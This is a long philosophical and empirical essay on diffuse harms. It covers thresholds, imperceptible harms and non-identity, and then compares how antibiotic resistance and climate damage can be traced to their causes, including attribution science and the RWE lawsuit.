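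Glover's own proposal resembles this rule but avoids its mistake. The teaching notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (Pomona College, 2021) explain his "Principle of Divisibility", which counts a harm too small to notice as a fraction of a noticeable one rather than as zero. Under this principle, a bandit who takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches does as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch. Each stolen bean leaves someone with less to eat, whereas the fifth man on the platform adds nothing that the miners need.

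### Whether an unnoticed harm is a harm

Parfit also rejected the assumption that a loss must be noticed to count as a loss. He thought a pain could become worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to detect. If so, a torturer who presses the button once would inflict a thousand tiny harms, which together would equal the harm he used to inflict on a single victim.

Kagan thinks pain can't get worse without the victim noticing. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim can't tell the difference between 777 switches being on and 778. Since the bad thing about pain is how it feels, Kagan holds that the 778th switch increases the current but not the pain.

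Kagan's doubt is reasonable, but it applies only to experiences. He allows that other parts of a person's well-being might shrink without their noticing. The tribesman who loses a bean has less food whether or not he misses it, and someone who dies a week early because of polluted air has lost a week of life even if they never find out. Most of the harm in the Volkswagen case was of this kind. The doubt is stronger in another of Kagan's examples, in which factories release harmless particles that darken the sky. If nobody can see the difference that one factory makes, and the only harm is a gloomier view, it's hard to say how that factory has harmed anyone.

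### Thresholds and expected cost

Kagan's own answer is that many acts which seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose that every thousandth act triggers a loss of 1,000 units, perhaps days of illness, and the other 999 acts do nothing. Someone who has no idea how many others will act has a one in 1,000 chance of making the difference, so

expected cost = (1/1,000 × 1,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1 unit.

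The act is worth doing only if it brings more than one unit of benefit. This stays true at a higher threshold as long as the loss grows in proportion, because a one in a million chance of losing a million units is also an expected loss of one unit.

Kagan works this out for a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number sold, not on the customer's place in line. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and would have done so if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 150 people buy one, he orders six crates, and any of the 150 could have reduced this to five by staying away. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a one in 25 chance of causing an extra crate to be ordered, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered. Parfit applied similar reasoning to American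 presidential elections. If a vote has a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit to one American.

Budolfson objects that people usually know more than this calculation assumes. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 if sales passed 18,000. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a one in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run, but its real chance is almost zero. Budolfson argues that supply chains contain many similar buffers. Shops sell off meat that has gone out of date, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by looking at their land, their budget and the price of feed.

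He is right that the chance need not be one in 1,000. Suppose the number of acts follows a bell curve centred halfway between two thresholds, with a standard deviation of 50. The nearest threshold is ten standard deviations away, and the expected harm from one more act is less than a billionth of a billionth of a unit. But if the curve is centred on a threshold, the chance that one more act crosses it is about one in 125, and the expected harm is about eight units. Better information therefore leaves some people with almost no reason to hold back and gives others a much stronger reason than a one in 1,000 chance would.

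Budolfson would reply that in real markets nearly everyone is far from a threshold. That may be true on a given day, but if a town that eats twice as much chicken has roughly twice as many chickens raised for it, producers must respond to sales at some point. A firm that bases its buffer on average sales will change its orders when the average changes, so the buffer may only delay the response.

Buffers also matter less when a harm falls directly on many people who differ. Suppose that each torture victim's pain rises in ten noticeable jumps, which come at different dial settings for different victims. One press moves every dial by one of its thousand steps, so each victim has a 1% chance of feeling a jump. On average ten victims will feel one, and the chance that none of them does is less than one in 20,000. The torturer can be almost certain that he is noticeably hurting someone, although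 he can't say whom. Air pollution probably works more like this than like the T-shirts, because in a large population some people's hearts and lungs will always be close to failing.

### Harms without thresholds

The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that some harms have no thresholds. Barnett discusses her version of another of Parfit's cases in *No Free Lunch*. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men in a desert are terribly thirsty. Water poured into a cart will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives every man one extra drop. One drop never seems to change how thirsty anybody feels, so there appears to be no chance, however small, that a particular pint will matter.

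Kagan claims that acts cannot together cause a noticeable harm if none of them makes a noticeable difference. If the victim of the torture machine is asked whether he is in pain each time a switch is turned on, he will say no at the start and yes by the time all thousand are on. His answer must change at some switch, and he must have noticed a difference when it was turned on.

Barnett reports two objections by Nefsky to this argument. First, Kagan's reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the bald man, in which removing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, although removing them all does. Many philosophers conclude that "bald" has vague boundaries, and "in pain" may have them too. Second, the change in the victim's answer proves less than Kagan needs, because a man who is unsure whether he is in pain has to change his answer at some switch, even if his feeling did not change at that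 switch.

Barnett's own argument avoids both objections. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top while everyone else moves down a step. If one drop never matters, the others lose nothing and she gains nearly a pint, so the group suffers less. But there is still one equally thirsty traveller on every step, so the group's total suffering should be unchanged.

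The problem is even clearer if they repeat the move 10,000 times. Each move is supposedly an improvement, yet everybody ends up back where they started. It seems much easier to give up the claim that a drop never matters. Someone might reply that each loss is too vague to count, but 9,999 of these losses together cancel a traveller's one large gain.

The staircase shows that some drops matter, and although a donor can't tell which, they can still use a drop's expected benefit. If 10,000 drops take a man from agony to comfort, the average drop provides a ten-thousandth of that relief. A pint shared among 10,000 men should then do about as much good as a pint given to one of them, unless the donor has reason to think the shared drops will be unusually ineffective.

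Nefsky proposes instead that an act can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, observes that people who vote for a candidate may think they are making real progress towards her election, even though they don't expect to decide it. On Nefsky's account, an act helps if it is part of what brings the outcome about and is not superfluous. It isn't superfluous as long as the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A pint poured into a half-empty cart therefore helps, but a pint offered when the men already have all they need does not.

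Nefsky's account fits how people talk about joint efforts. But Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that it gives problematic results in some cases, and that any reason we have to contribute can't be the one Nefsky identifies. If a pint leaves every man as thirsty as before, it is hard to see why helping in Nefsky's sense should matter to the donor, or how much thirst she should endure in order to help. A theory based on expected consequences can at least answer the second question. Nye (2024) defends such a theory, holding that reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit.

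### One person's emissions

In 2005 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it was wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a drive on a sunny Sunday for fun. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he argued that no storm, flood, drought or heat wave can be traced to that drive, so the drive harms nobody. He still thought governments had to act on climate change and citizens should press them to do so.

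In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions are about one two-billionth of current and near-term world emissions. Round numbers give a similar result. A person who emits 20 tonnes a year for 80 years emits 1,600 tonnes, while a world that emits 40 billion tonnes a year emits 3.2 trillion in the same time. Nolt then assumed that these world emissions would cause serious suffering or death for four billion people over the next thousand years, which he presented as a low figure. Four billion divided by two billion is two, so the average American seriously harms or kills about two people. Avram Hiller used this estimate to argue that a Sunday drive does about as much expected harm as ruining someone's afternoon.

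The figure of four billion is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure it, because it depends on a thousand years of technology, migration and politics. It also counts deaths together with lesser suffering. The final division assumes that everyone causes an equal share of the total, like the rule that failed in the case of the miners. If damage accelerates as the world warms, an extra tonne does more harm than the average tonne, and if there are large buffers, it may do less. The average American's share also includes emissions from armies, roads and hospitals, which a person can't avoid by driving less.

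John Broome's estimate in *Climate Matters* (2012) is much lower. He calculated that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country will wipe out a little more than six months of healthy human life. If Nolt's two victims lost 30 years each, Nolt's estimate would be over a hundred times higher than Broome's. Broome still thought the harm serious enough that people should reduce or offset their emissions.

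These estimates concern a lifetime, while the dispute over a single drive is about timing. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes Budolfson's argument that if one drive pushes the atmosphere to a danger point, the emissions of billions of other people would have done so almost immediately anyway. A 50-mile trip in a large SUV produces about 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which the whole world emits in about 25 millionths of a second. Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a delay this short could change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that the drive is as likely to prevent a disaster in this way as to cause one, so the two chances cancel out.

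Nefsky allows one exception. If world emissions peaked just as they reached a danger point, later emissions would not have crossed it anyway, so every earlier drive would have made a difference. She thinks this coincidence is highly unlikely. But much of the carbon dioxide from a drive stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so when the world stops emitting, those 30 kilograms will have made the total higher, not just made it rise sooner. A drive can make a difference without this coincidence if damage rises fairly smoothly with the total, as it might when millions of farms, coasts and people each have their own breaking point.

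Broome makes a related argument about gradual processes such as rising seas. Nefsky replies that an extra trillionth of a metre of water need not make any of the harm worse. This repeats the claim about drops of water, and Barnett's staircase is a reason to doubt it here too.

Nefsky's main objection to judging acts by their expected harm is that it can't distinguish between two people she calls Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green. Lavish heats an indoor pool, often flies away for the weekend, and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and very occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods for a hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, then judging by expected harm, both drives are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks that Lavish is acting wrongly and Green is not.

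She concludes that the duty to limit emissions must be imperfect, which leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. A defender of expected harm could accept that Green's drive is slightly wrong and point out that she does far less harm over a year. That conclusion seems tolerable, although people who have already given up nearly everything might not welcome it.

### People who would not otherwise have existed

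In the cases so far, the victims would have existed whatever anybody did. Parfit noticed that this is often false of people in the distant future. Who is born depends on which sperm meets which egg, so a couple who conceive a month later will almost certainly have a different child. A large change in energy or transport policy alters whom people meet and when they have children, and after a century or two there may be nobody alive who would have existed without the change.

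Suppose a community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for a while and then much worse for centuries. The people who live in those later centuries have hard lives that are still worth living, and they would never have been born if the community had chosen conservation. The policy therefore seems to have made none of them worse off, which is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Under the counterfactual account of harm, there is no W₀ (the life they would have had under conservation) to compare with their actual lives.

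Nobody can identify the statistical victims of air pollution. Historians of the future may be able to name everyone whom a drought impoverished, but still find no one who would have been better off under another policy, because different people would have been born. This problem grows with time. Most people who will suffer in the heat waves of the next 20 years are already alive, but the problem applies to most of the thousand years in Nolt's estimate.

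Parfit thought it should make no moral difference whether the same people would have existed either way. He compared two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women for an illness that would otherwise disable their children. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have healthy children instead of different, disabled ones. If each programme leads to a thousand more healthy births a year, most people would probably find it strange to think the second less worthwhile, although it makes no child better off.

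Parfit therefore suggested a principle that does not require a victim: if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. This principle does not apply when the numbers differ, as they surely would after centuries of different policies. Adding up everyone's well-being seems to favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller and very happy one. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and in 1984 he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided it without other serious faults.

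Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman changed the definition of harm, defending views on which an act can harm people by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or early death, even if they would not otherwise have existed. The impoverished descendants then count as victims and can complain. But every child will suffer pain at some point, so ordinary parents would also count as harming their children. Defenders of the view have to explain why the good things in a life justify having a child but don't justify using up the world's resources.

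### Whether many tiny harms add up to a great one

Tiny harms can all fall on one person or be spread over many. In the torture cases, each victim receives a thousand small increases in pain and ends up in agony. If a million people each have a headache, nobody suffers anything worse than a headache, and philosophers disagree about whether a million headaches can be worse than one death.

The two questions come together in a variation by Nefsky, in which each torturer gets a noticeable benefit from adding a barely perceptible amount of pain to one shared victim. Each act seems worthwhile, yet the result seems monstrous. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that a consequentialist faces no such conflict. If each benefit outweighs the pain added, then all the benefits together outweigh the agony, and if they don't, the individual acts weren't worthwhile either. This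 reasoning holds if one person's agony can be weighed against small pleasures for a thousand others, but many people would deny that it can.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, put the problem in formal terms. In their definition, the harm an act does to one person is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is how well the person fares, u′ is how well they would have fared under an alternative, and d is a default, meaning a level they could reasonably expect. (The act must also have caused the outcome, and if there are several alternatives the largest difference counts.) Without the default, a diner who left a 20% tip would harm the waiter by not emptying her wallet.

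The choice of default matters a great deal when losses are small. Suppose a million people each lose 0.001 units. If the default is the level they would otherwise have had, the total harm is 1,000 units. If the default is 0.001 units lower, the total harm is zero. A slow decline might never count as harm if the default depended on people's expectations and those fell along with their circumstances.

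Beckers and colleagues think that adding up everyone's expected harm, the obvious way to measure harm to a society, can mislead. One of their examples is a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one early death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also think it reasonable for five million people with headaches to each take a one in a million risk of dying by driving to get medicine, so the headaches seem worse than the risks. But if poisonous gas exposed five million people to the same risk, that would seem worse than one death, which makes the three judgments circular.

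Beckers and colleagues avoid the circularity by replacing each probability with a weight that reflects how people respond to it. People treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two risks no longer get equal weight. This plausibly describes how people think, but it seems a poor guide to diffuse harms, because five million one-in-a-million risks of death amount to five expected deaths, whether the cause is traffic or gas.

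One of their own examples shows how much harm can be missed by ignoring small probabilities. A driverless car has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit, and on one in two million at 80% of that speed. If such small probabilities are given no weight, the faster car comes out better, and many buyers would prefer it. But over a billion trips it would kill 500 more people. Parfit counted ignoring very small chances among his "mistakes in moral mathematics", and this looks like the same mistake.

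They also suggest adding a penalty to the total when the average harm in some identifiable group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, it seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are a random sample. The penalty is a sensible safeguard against discrimination, but it never applies to a harm spread evenly over everybody. If two policies do the same total harm, the more diffuse one can therefore be rated better than the other, but never worse.

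Some philosophers deny that harms can simply be added up. Alex Voorhoeve, whose view Barnett discusses, holds that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if someone with the weaker claim could permissibly satisfy it instead of a stranger's stronger claim. Nobody may cure his own headache when he could save a stranger's life instead, so on this view no number of headaches outweighs a death.

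On Voorhoeve's view, as on Frick's contractualism, the tiny risk that one Volkswagen's exhaust imposed on each person might therefore not count. The deaths that all the cars caused together would almost certainly count, because a claim not to be killed is as strong as any.

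## Antibiotic resistance and climate change compared

A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold can defend the decision in much the same way as someone who drives for pleasure on a Sunday. Nobody will ever trace a death to that one prescription, and another doctor would probably have written it anyway. Antibiotic resistance and climate change both build up from billions of such acts, but the link between cause and victim becomes untraceable at a different point in each.

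### How one person's pills become another person's infection

Bacteria become resistant to a drug by mutating or by picking up genes from other bacteria. Suppose a patient's gut holds a million bacteria of some species, of which 100 are resistant to an antibiotic. (Real numbers are far larger.) The antibiotic kills 99.9% of the susceptible ones, leaving about 1,000, and none of the resistant ones. The resistant share has risen from 0.01% to about 9%, and the survivors have room to multiply. The patient may feel well while carrying the resistant bacteria and pass them on to a relative or to the patient in the next hospital bed. Months later that person has an operation, the bacteria get into the wound, and the usual drug doesn't work.

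*Antimicrobial Use and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Lipsitch and Samore, 2002) describes several routes from treatment to resistance. In tuberculosis, a few resistant mutants can survive inadequate treatment, replace the susceptible bacteria, and infect other people. With many other bacteria, resistance rarely arises during treatment, but the drug kills many of the patient's normal bacteria, which makes it easier to catch a resistant strain from someone else. Patients who already carry a resistant strain may shed more of it once the drug has killed its competitors.

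An antibiotic can also help a resistant strain spread by successfully treating the patient. Carrying one strain of a bacterium makes a person less likely to pick up another. Suppose Anna's pills wipe out a susceptible strain that her colleague Ben would have caught from her, and Ben catches a resistant strain from a stranger instead. Ben would not have the resistant strain if Anna had not taken the pills, so her prescription is one of the reasons he has it. But he caught no bacteria from her, so no test of his bacteria could identify her prescription as a cause.

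### What is measurable near the prescription

The effect of antibiotics on resistance is fairly easy to see in the patient who takes them. *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance* (Costelloe et al., 2010) reviewed 24 studies, mostly of patients treated for urinary or respiratory infections. For urinary bacteria, the odds of resistance were 2.5 times higher within two months of treatment and 1.33 times higher within a year. If 20% of untreated patients had resistant bacteria, about 38% of treated patients would have them within two months and 25% within a year. In the one study that followed patients forward over a long period, the odds were 12.2 times higher after a week and 2.2 times higher after six months.

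Even when a patient took the antibiotics themselves, the cause of their resistant bacteria is uncertain. On the assumed figures, the probability that the pills caused the resistance is at least 1 − 20/38, or about 47%. Nineteen of the 24 studies were observational, so part of the difference may come from patients who are prone to infections and had already taken many antibiotics.

The harm is much harder to trace once resistance spreads to other people. Lipsitch and Samore note that some studies found little or no extra risk for the treated patient, although the same drugs had clearly made resistance more common in the population. Untreated people catch resistant strains too, which violates the "no interference" condition, so a study that compares individuals can miss most of the harm.

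Results also depend on what researchers count. *Practice-Level Association between Antibiotic Prescribing and Resistance* compared general practices and found no link between prescribing and the share of urine samples with resistant bacteria. But practices that prescribed more had more resistant samples per registered patient. Both results could be correct, and the second might partly reflect some doctors sending more samples to the laboratory. *Uses of mathematical modeling to estimate the impact of mass drug administration* cites an earlier analysis in which 67% of 243 studies found that resistance rose with antibiotic use, but concludes that the relationship between one person's use and resistance in the population is still not well understood.

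Lipsitch and Samore recommended randomly assigning whole communities to different treatments, but in 2002 they knew of no published trial of resistance that had done so. A trial in Niger has since randomly assigned villages to either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. Health workers gave the assigned treatment to young children twice a year, and the drug reduced child deaths by 14%.

Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin*, tested 300 children from another 30 villages for resistance genes. Half the villages received azithromycin and half a placebo. After two years, resistance to azithromycin's family of antibiotics had risen sharply in the treated villages. It had not risen in the placebo villages, regardless of how much azithromycin the surrounding villages had received (rank correlation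 −0.05, p = 0.83).

This is good news for Niger and for anyone who hopes to measure diffuse harms, because the placebo villages still worked as a comparison group. But 15 placebo villages over two years are a small test of resistance, which may spread over decades. *Assessment of Spillover of Antimicrobial Resistance to Untreated Children 7–12 Years Old*, an analysis of the same trial, covers older children who had not been given the drug. Resistance genes were 3.4 percentage points more common in them where younger children had received it, but the confidence interval ran from −4.1 to 10.8, which is compatible with either no spillover or a good deal of it.

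### What one prescription costs other people

Economists call a harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. The patient and doctor weigh the benefit of antibiotics against their price and side effects, while the resulting resistance harms later patients.

Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*, tried to put a figure on that cost in Thailand and the United States. For each of five kinds of bacteria they calculated

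cost per dose = ρ × (D + I) / Q

where D is the extra cost of treating resistant infections, I is the income lost through early deaths, Q is the number of doses of the drugs thought to promote the resistance, and ρ stands for the part that human antibiotic use plays. They then added up the results for all the bacteria that a drug affects. A course of a broad-spectrum penicillin came to about $10 in Thailand and $9 in the United States. For co-amoxiclav, a drug of this type, the plausible range in Thailand ran from about $3 to $32.

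The weak point is ρ, the share of the cost of resistance attributed to human antibiotic use. The researchers set it equal to the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.52. But a correlation of 0.37 shows only that countries using more of a drug tend to have more resistance. The share of the cost that human use causes could be much higher or lower than 37%.

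Other methods give very different answers. *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed* estimates $13 per American outpatient prescription. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*, which notes that there is no agreed method, gets $357 with one of its two approaches. That approach divides a forecast of the yearly global economic loss from resistance, about $2.8 trillion, by about 8 billion prescriptions a year. It therefore counts resistance caused by farmers giving antibiotics to animals as a cost of human prescriptions, and it assumes that every prescription does equal harm. The externality is clearly real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

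### Two ways of counting the deaths

The most thorough estimates of deaths come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) used 520 million records to estimate that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with bacterial resistance, including 1.14 million attributable to it.

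The two figures are based on different comparisons. Suppose that 1,000 people have a resistant bloodstream infection and 200 die, and that 150 would have died if ordinary drugs had worked. The 50 extra deaths are *attributable* to resistance. All 200 deaths are *associated* with resistance, because here the comparison is with these people having no infection.

The right comparison depends on what would have happened without resistance. As *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) explains, nobody knows how many of the patients would have had a treatable infection instead and how many would have had none. If resistant strains replace susceptible ones, the lower figure is correct. But Shrestha and colleagues cite strong indications that infections with MRSA, a resistant bacterium common in hospitals, occur in addition to susceptible infections. In that case, resistance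 also accounts for some of the difference between 1.14 and 4.71 million.

The distinction between deaths caused by resistance and deaths linked to it is easily lost. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* attributes over a million deaths in 2021 to resistance and links it to 4.7 million "others", which counts the first million twice because the 4.7 million already includes them.

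Deaths associated with resistance rose only from 4.77 million in 1990 to 4.94 million in 2019, although the world's population grew substantially. Naghavi and colleagues found that a fall in the death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, would by itself have prevented about 3.1 million deaths a year, while the growing proportion of resistant infections would by itself have added 675,000. Better hygiene, vaccines and hospital care therefore hid most of the damage from anyone who looked only at the total. The researchers expect 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance in 2050.

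These numbers depend on some bold assumptions. The sepsis model used detailed data from only 23 countries. Because data were sparse, the researchers assumed that a resistant infection raises the risk of death equally at every age and in every country.

The World Health Organization (WHO) measures the share of tested infections that are resistant. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. *Antibiotic resistance surges globally, UN health agency warns* (Mishra, 2025) reports that one in six confirmed infections was resistant in 2023, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations WHO tracks. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that these figures cover only the infections that the surveillance system detected. Nearly half of all countries sent WHO no data for 2023,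 and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable figures.

### The patient with a name

Even when the person who died of a resistant infection is known, it is often unclear whether resistance caused the death, because the person might have died of a susceptible infection too. In the GRAM estimates, 1.14 million of the 4.71 million deaths associated with resistance are attributable to it, or 24%. If those estimates are right and resistance never saves anyone, patients who died with a resistant infection would have had, on average, about a one in four chance of surviving an equivalent susceptible one. Some cases are much clearer, for instance when a healthy young person dies after every available drug has failed.

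Even the laboratory report is often missing. In a 2026 WHO survey of 183 countries, only 36% had a national reference laboratory able to test all the bacteria and fungi that WHO monitors. Where laboratories lack the equipment to test for resistance, a death from it looks like any other death from infection, and the number of victims can only be estimated statistically.

The prescriptions are even harder to find. They may include antibiotics given for other people's colds, for an operation in another country 20 years ago, or to pigs. *Population-level impacts of antibiotic usage on the human gut microbiome* suggests that a community's antibiotic use shapes the resistance genes in its members' guts, even in people who took no antibiotics. The researchers call this only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the relevant prescriptions might include most of the antibiotic prescriptions that the community's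 doctors ever wrote.

### How much more likely a heatwave became

In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen asked in *Nature* whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. Scientists at the time usually said that no single weather event could be blamed on climate change, since heatwaves and floods have always happened. Allen suggested asking how much climate change had altered the risk of such an event.

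Let P₁ be the yearly probability of an event at least as severe as the one that occurred, and P₀ the probability in a climate without human emissions. The fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

Climate scientists estimate P₁ and P₀ by running climate models many times, with and without the extra greenhouse gases, and checking the results against weather records. The formula is the same as 1 − 1/RR in the medicine example.

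Otto and colleagues (2012) calculated that heat as severe as the Russian heatwave of 2010 had become three times as likely, going from about once in 99 years in the 1960s to once in 33 years in the 2000s. If human emissions caused the whole change, the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − (1/99)/(1/33) = 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. Two out of every three such heatwaves in the new climate would be excess, but nobody can say which two, as with the 50 excess cases of lung disease.

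Otto and colleagues showed that two earlier, seemingly contradictory studies of the same heatwave could both be right. One had concluded that the heatwave was mostly natural, the other that it would probably not have happened without warming. Warming had added only a little to the temperature, but enough to make a rare extreme three times as common.

A FAR of 67% does not mean that emissions caused 67% of the deaths in the heatwave, because without warming Russia might still have had a slightly cooler heatwave that summer and lost nearly as many people.

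### From one company's fuel to a region's losses

Event attribution links damage to human emissions in general. A court would also need to know whose emissions they were. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, try to provide the whole chain, in four steps:

1. They add up a company's emissions, including those from customers who burn its fuel.
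2. They run a simple climate model with everyone's emissions and again without that company's. The difference between the runs is the company's share of global warming.
3. They work out how much hotter that share made the hottest days in each region.
4. They convert the extra heat into lost income, using the relationship between extreme heat and economic growth in past data.

Callahan and Mankin found that emissions from Chevron, the largest emitter among investor-owned companies in their data, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. Tropical regions, which did least to cause the warming, suffered disproportionately. They conclude that science is no longer an obstacle to taking climate liability claims to court.

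That seems right about the early steps but too confident about the last. The highest figure for Chevron is more than four times the lowest, and economists still disagree about how much heat slows growth. The method also covers only heat. Catanoso points out in *Study in Nature lays out new pathway to assess climate liability* that a victim of Hurricane Helene in North Carolina would have to show how warming heated the Gulf of Mexico, how this added moisture to the storm, and how the moisture caused the flood.

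These limits matter for cases already in the courts. Callahan and Mankin cite a lawsuit by Multnomah County, Oregon, over a heat dome, which suits their method fairly well. They also cite one by towns in Puerto Rico that blames oil companies for the hurricanes of 2017, which their method doesn't cover.

The second step of the calculation is open to a different objection. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) explains that many liability cases depend on whether the plaintiff would have suffered "but for" the defendant's actions. The simulation removes Chevron's emissions and leaves everyone else's unchanged, but if Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold much of the same oil. Thompson found this excuse in large organisations, and it has the same flaw here because every oil company could use it. A court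 that rejects it still has to decide how to divide responsibility between the company that sold the fuel and the drivers who burned it.

### A farmer, a power company and a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide who owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below the glacial lake Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake burst its banks and killed at least 1,800 people, and melting ice has since made it much larger. In 2015 Lliuya sued the German power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood, about €17,000, because researchers had estimated that RWE had produced this share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. They later lowered the estimate to 0.38%.

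On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim. An expert had put the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house in the next 30 years at about 1%, and expected any water that got there to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. The judges held that this was not the imminent threat German law requires.

The court largely sided with Lliuya on the legal principle, though. It accepted that a large emitter can be liable under the section of the German Civil Code that lets owners stop interference with their property, a section usually applied between neighbours. RWE had argued that Peru was too far away, that it was one emitter among millions, and that it had permits for its power stations. The court rejected all three arguments as general defences. It said that if a real threat existed, an emitter might have to pay for protection in proportion to its share of emissions,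 even before any damage occurred.

Because the danger to the house was so small, the court never had to rule on whether RWE's emissions had helped to enlarge the lake. Stuart-Smith and colleagues (2021) had studied part of that question and concluded that natural variation alone almost certainly could not explain the glacier's retreat.

Lliuya's claim had a named claimant and a named defendant, so it did not fail for either of the reasons that usually defeat claims over diffuse harms. It also avoided the strict "but for" test. Without RWE's 0.38% of emissions, the lake would be about as dangerous as it is now, so under that test RWE and nearly every other emitter would owe nothing. Liability in proportion to emissions avoids this problem, but only because somebody can calculate each emitter's share.

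Two months later, on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. The judges agreed unanimously that states have a duty under international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state which breaches it may have to make reparation. They kept the usual requirement of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage, and divided it into two questions: whether climate change caused a given event or trend, and how far the damage can be attributed to a particular state. They thought the link was harder to establish than for local pollution, but not impossible, and left it to be settled case by case. The opinion isn't binding, and the court didn't order anyone to pay.

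In December 2025 a Swiss court in Zug agreed to hear a claim against the cement company Holcim by four residents of Pari, an Indonesian island threatened by the rising sea. The court did not decide whether Holcim was liable. As of May 2025, according to Insurance Journal, a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded and none had led to liability damages.

### Where each trail breaks

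| | Antibiotic resistance | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | Days in the patient, years or decades in the population | About ten years for most of the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide, centuries for the full rise in sea level |
| **Reversibility** | Tends to fade in the patient within a year; in the population it depends on the drug and the bacterium | Very slow, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
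| **Source end** | Usually lost, since nobody can list the prescriptions that favoured a strain | Known for large emitters as a share of the total, lost for a single drive |
| **Victim end** | Patient identifiable if a laboratory tests for resistance, but might have died anyway | Damaged places and people often identifiable, but the event might have happened anyway |
| **Common measure** | None, because doses of different drugs do different amounts of harm | A tonne of carbon dioxide |

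Climate change is easier to trace to its sources than antibiotic resistance, mostly because emissions have a common measure. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Essen warms the planet as much as a tonne from Lima. Total warming is also roughly proportional to total emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (2021) put it at about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, so we can estimate that a company responsible for 50 billion tonnes has added about 0.02°C without tracing individual molecules.

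A dose of antibiotics has no such fixed effect. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a course of narrow-spectrum penicillin costs society $2.80 in Thailand and $18.60 in the United States, because different resistant bacteria cause most of the damage in the two countries. For carbapenems, which doctors keep for serious infections, the cost is higher in Thailand, at $12.80, than in the United States, at $2.70. Even if these figures are very inaccurate, an investigator could not calculate a hospital's share of the world's resistance by adding up its prescriptions.

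Resistance may or may not fall when doctors prescribe an antibiotic less. When Finnish doctors cut back on one group of antibiotics in the early 1990s, resistance to it in a common throat bacterium fell from 16.5% to 8.6% in four years. British doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides during the same decade, yet resistance to them in *E. coli* at a London hospital rose from 40% to 46%. Bacteria often carry several resistance genes together, so using one drug can maintain resistance to another that doctors stopped prescribing long ago.

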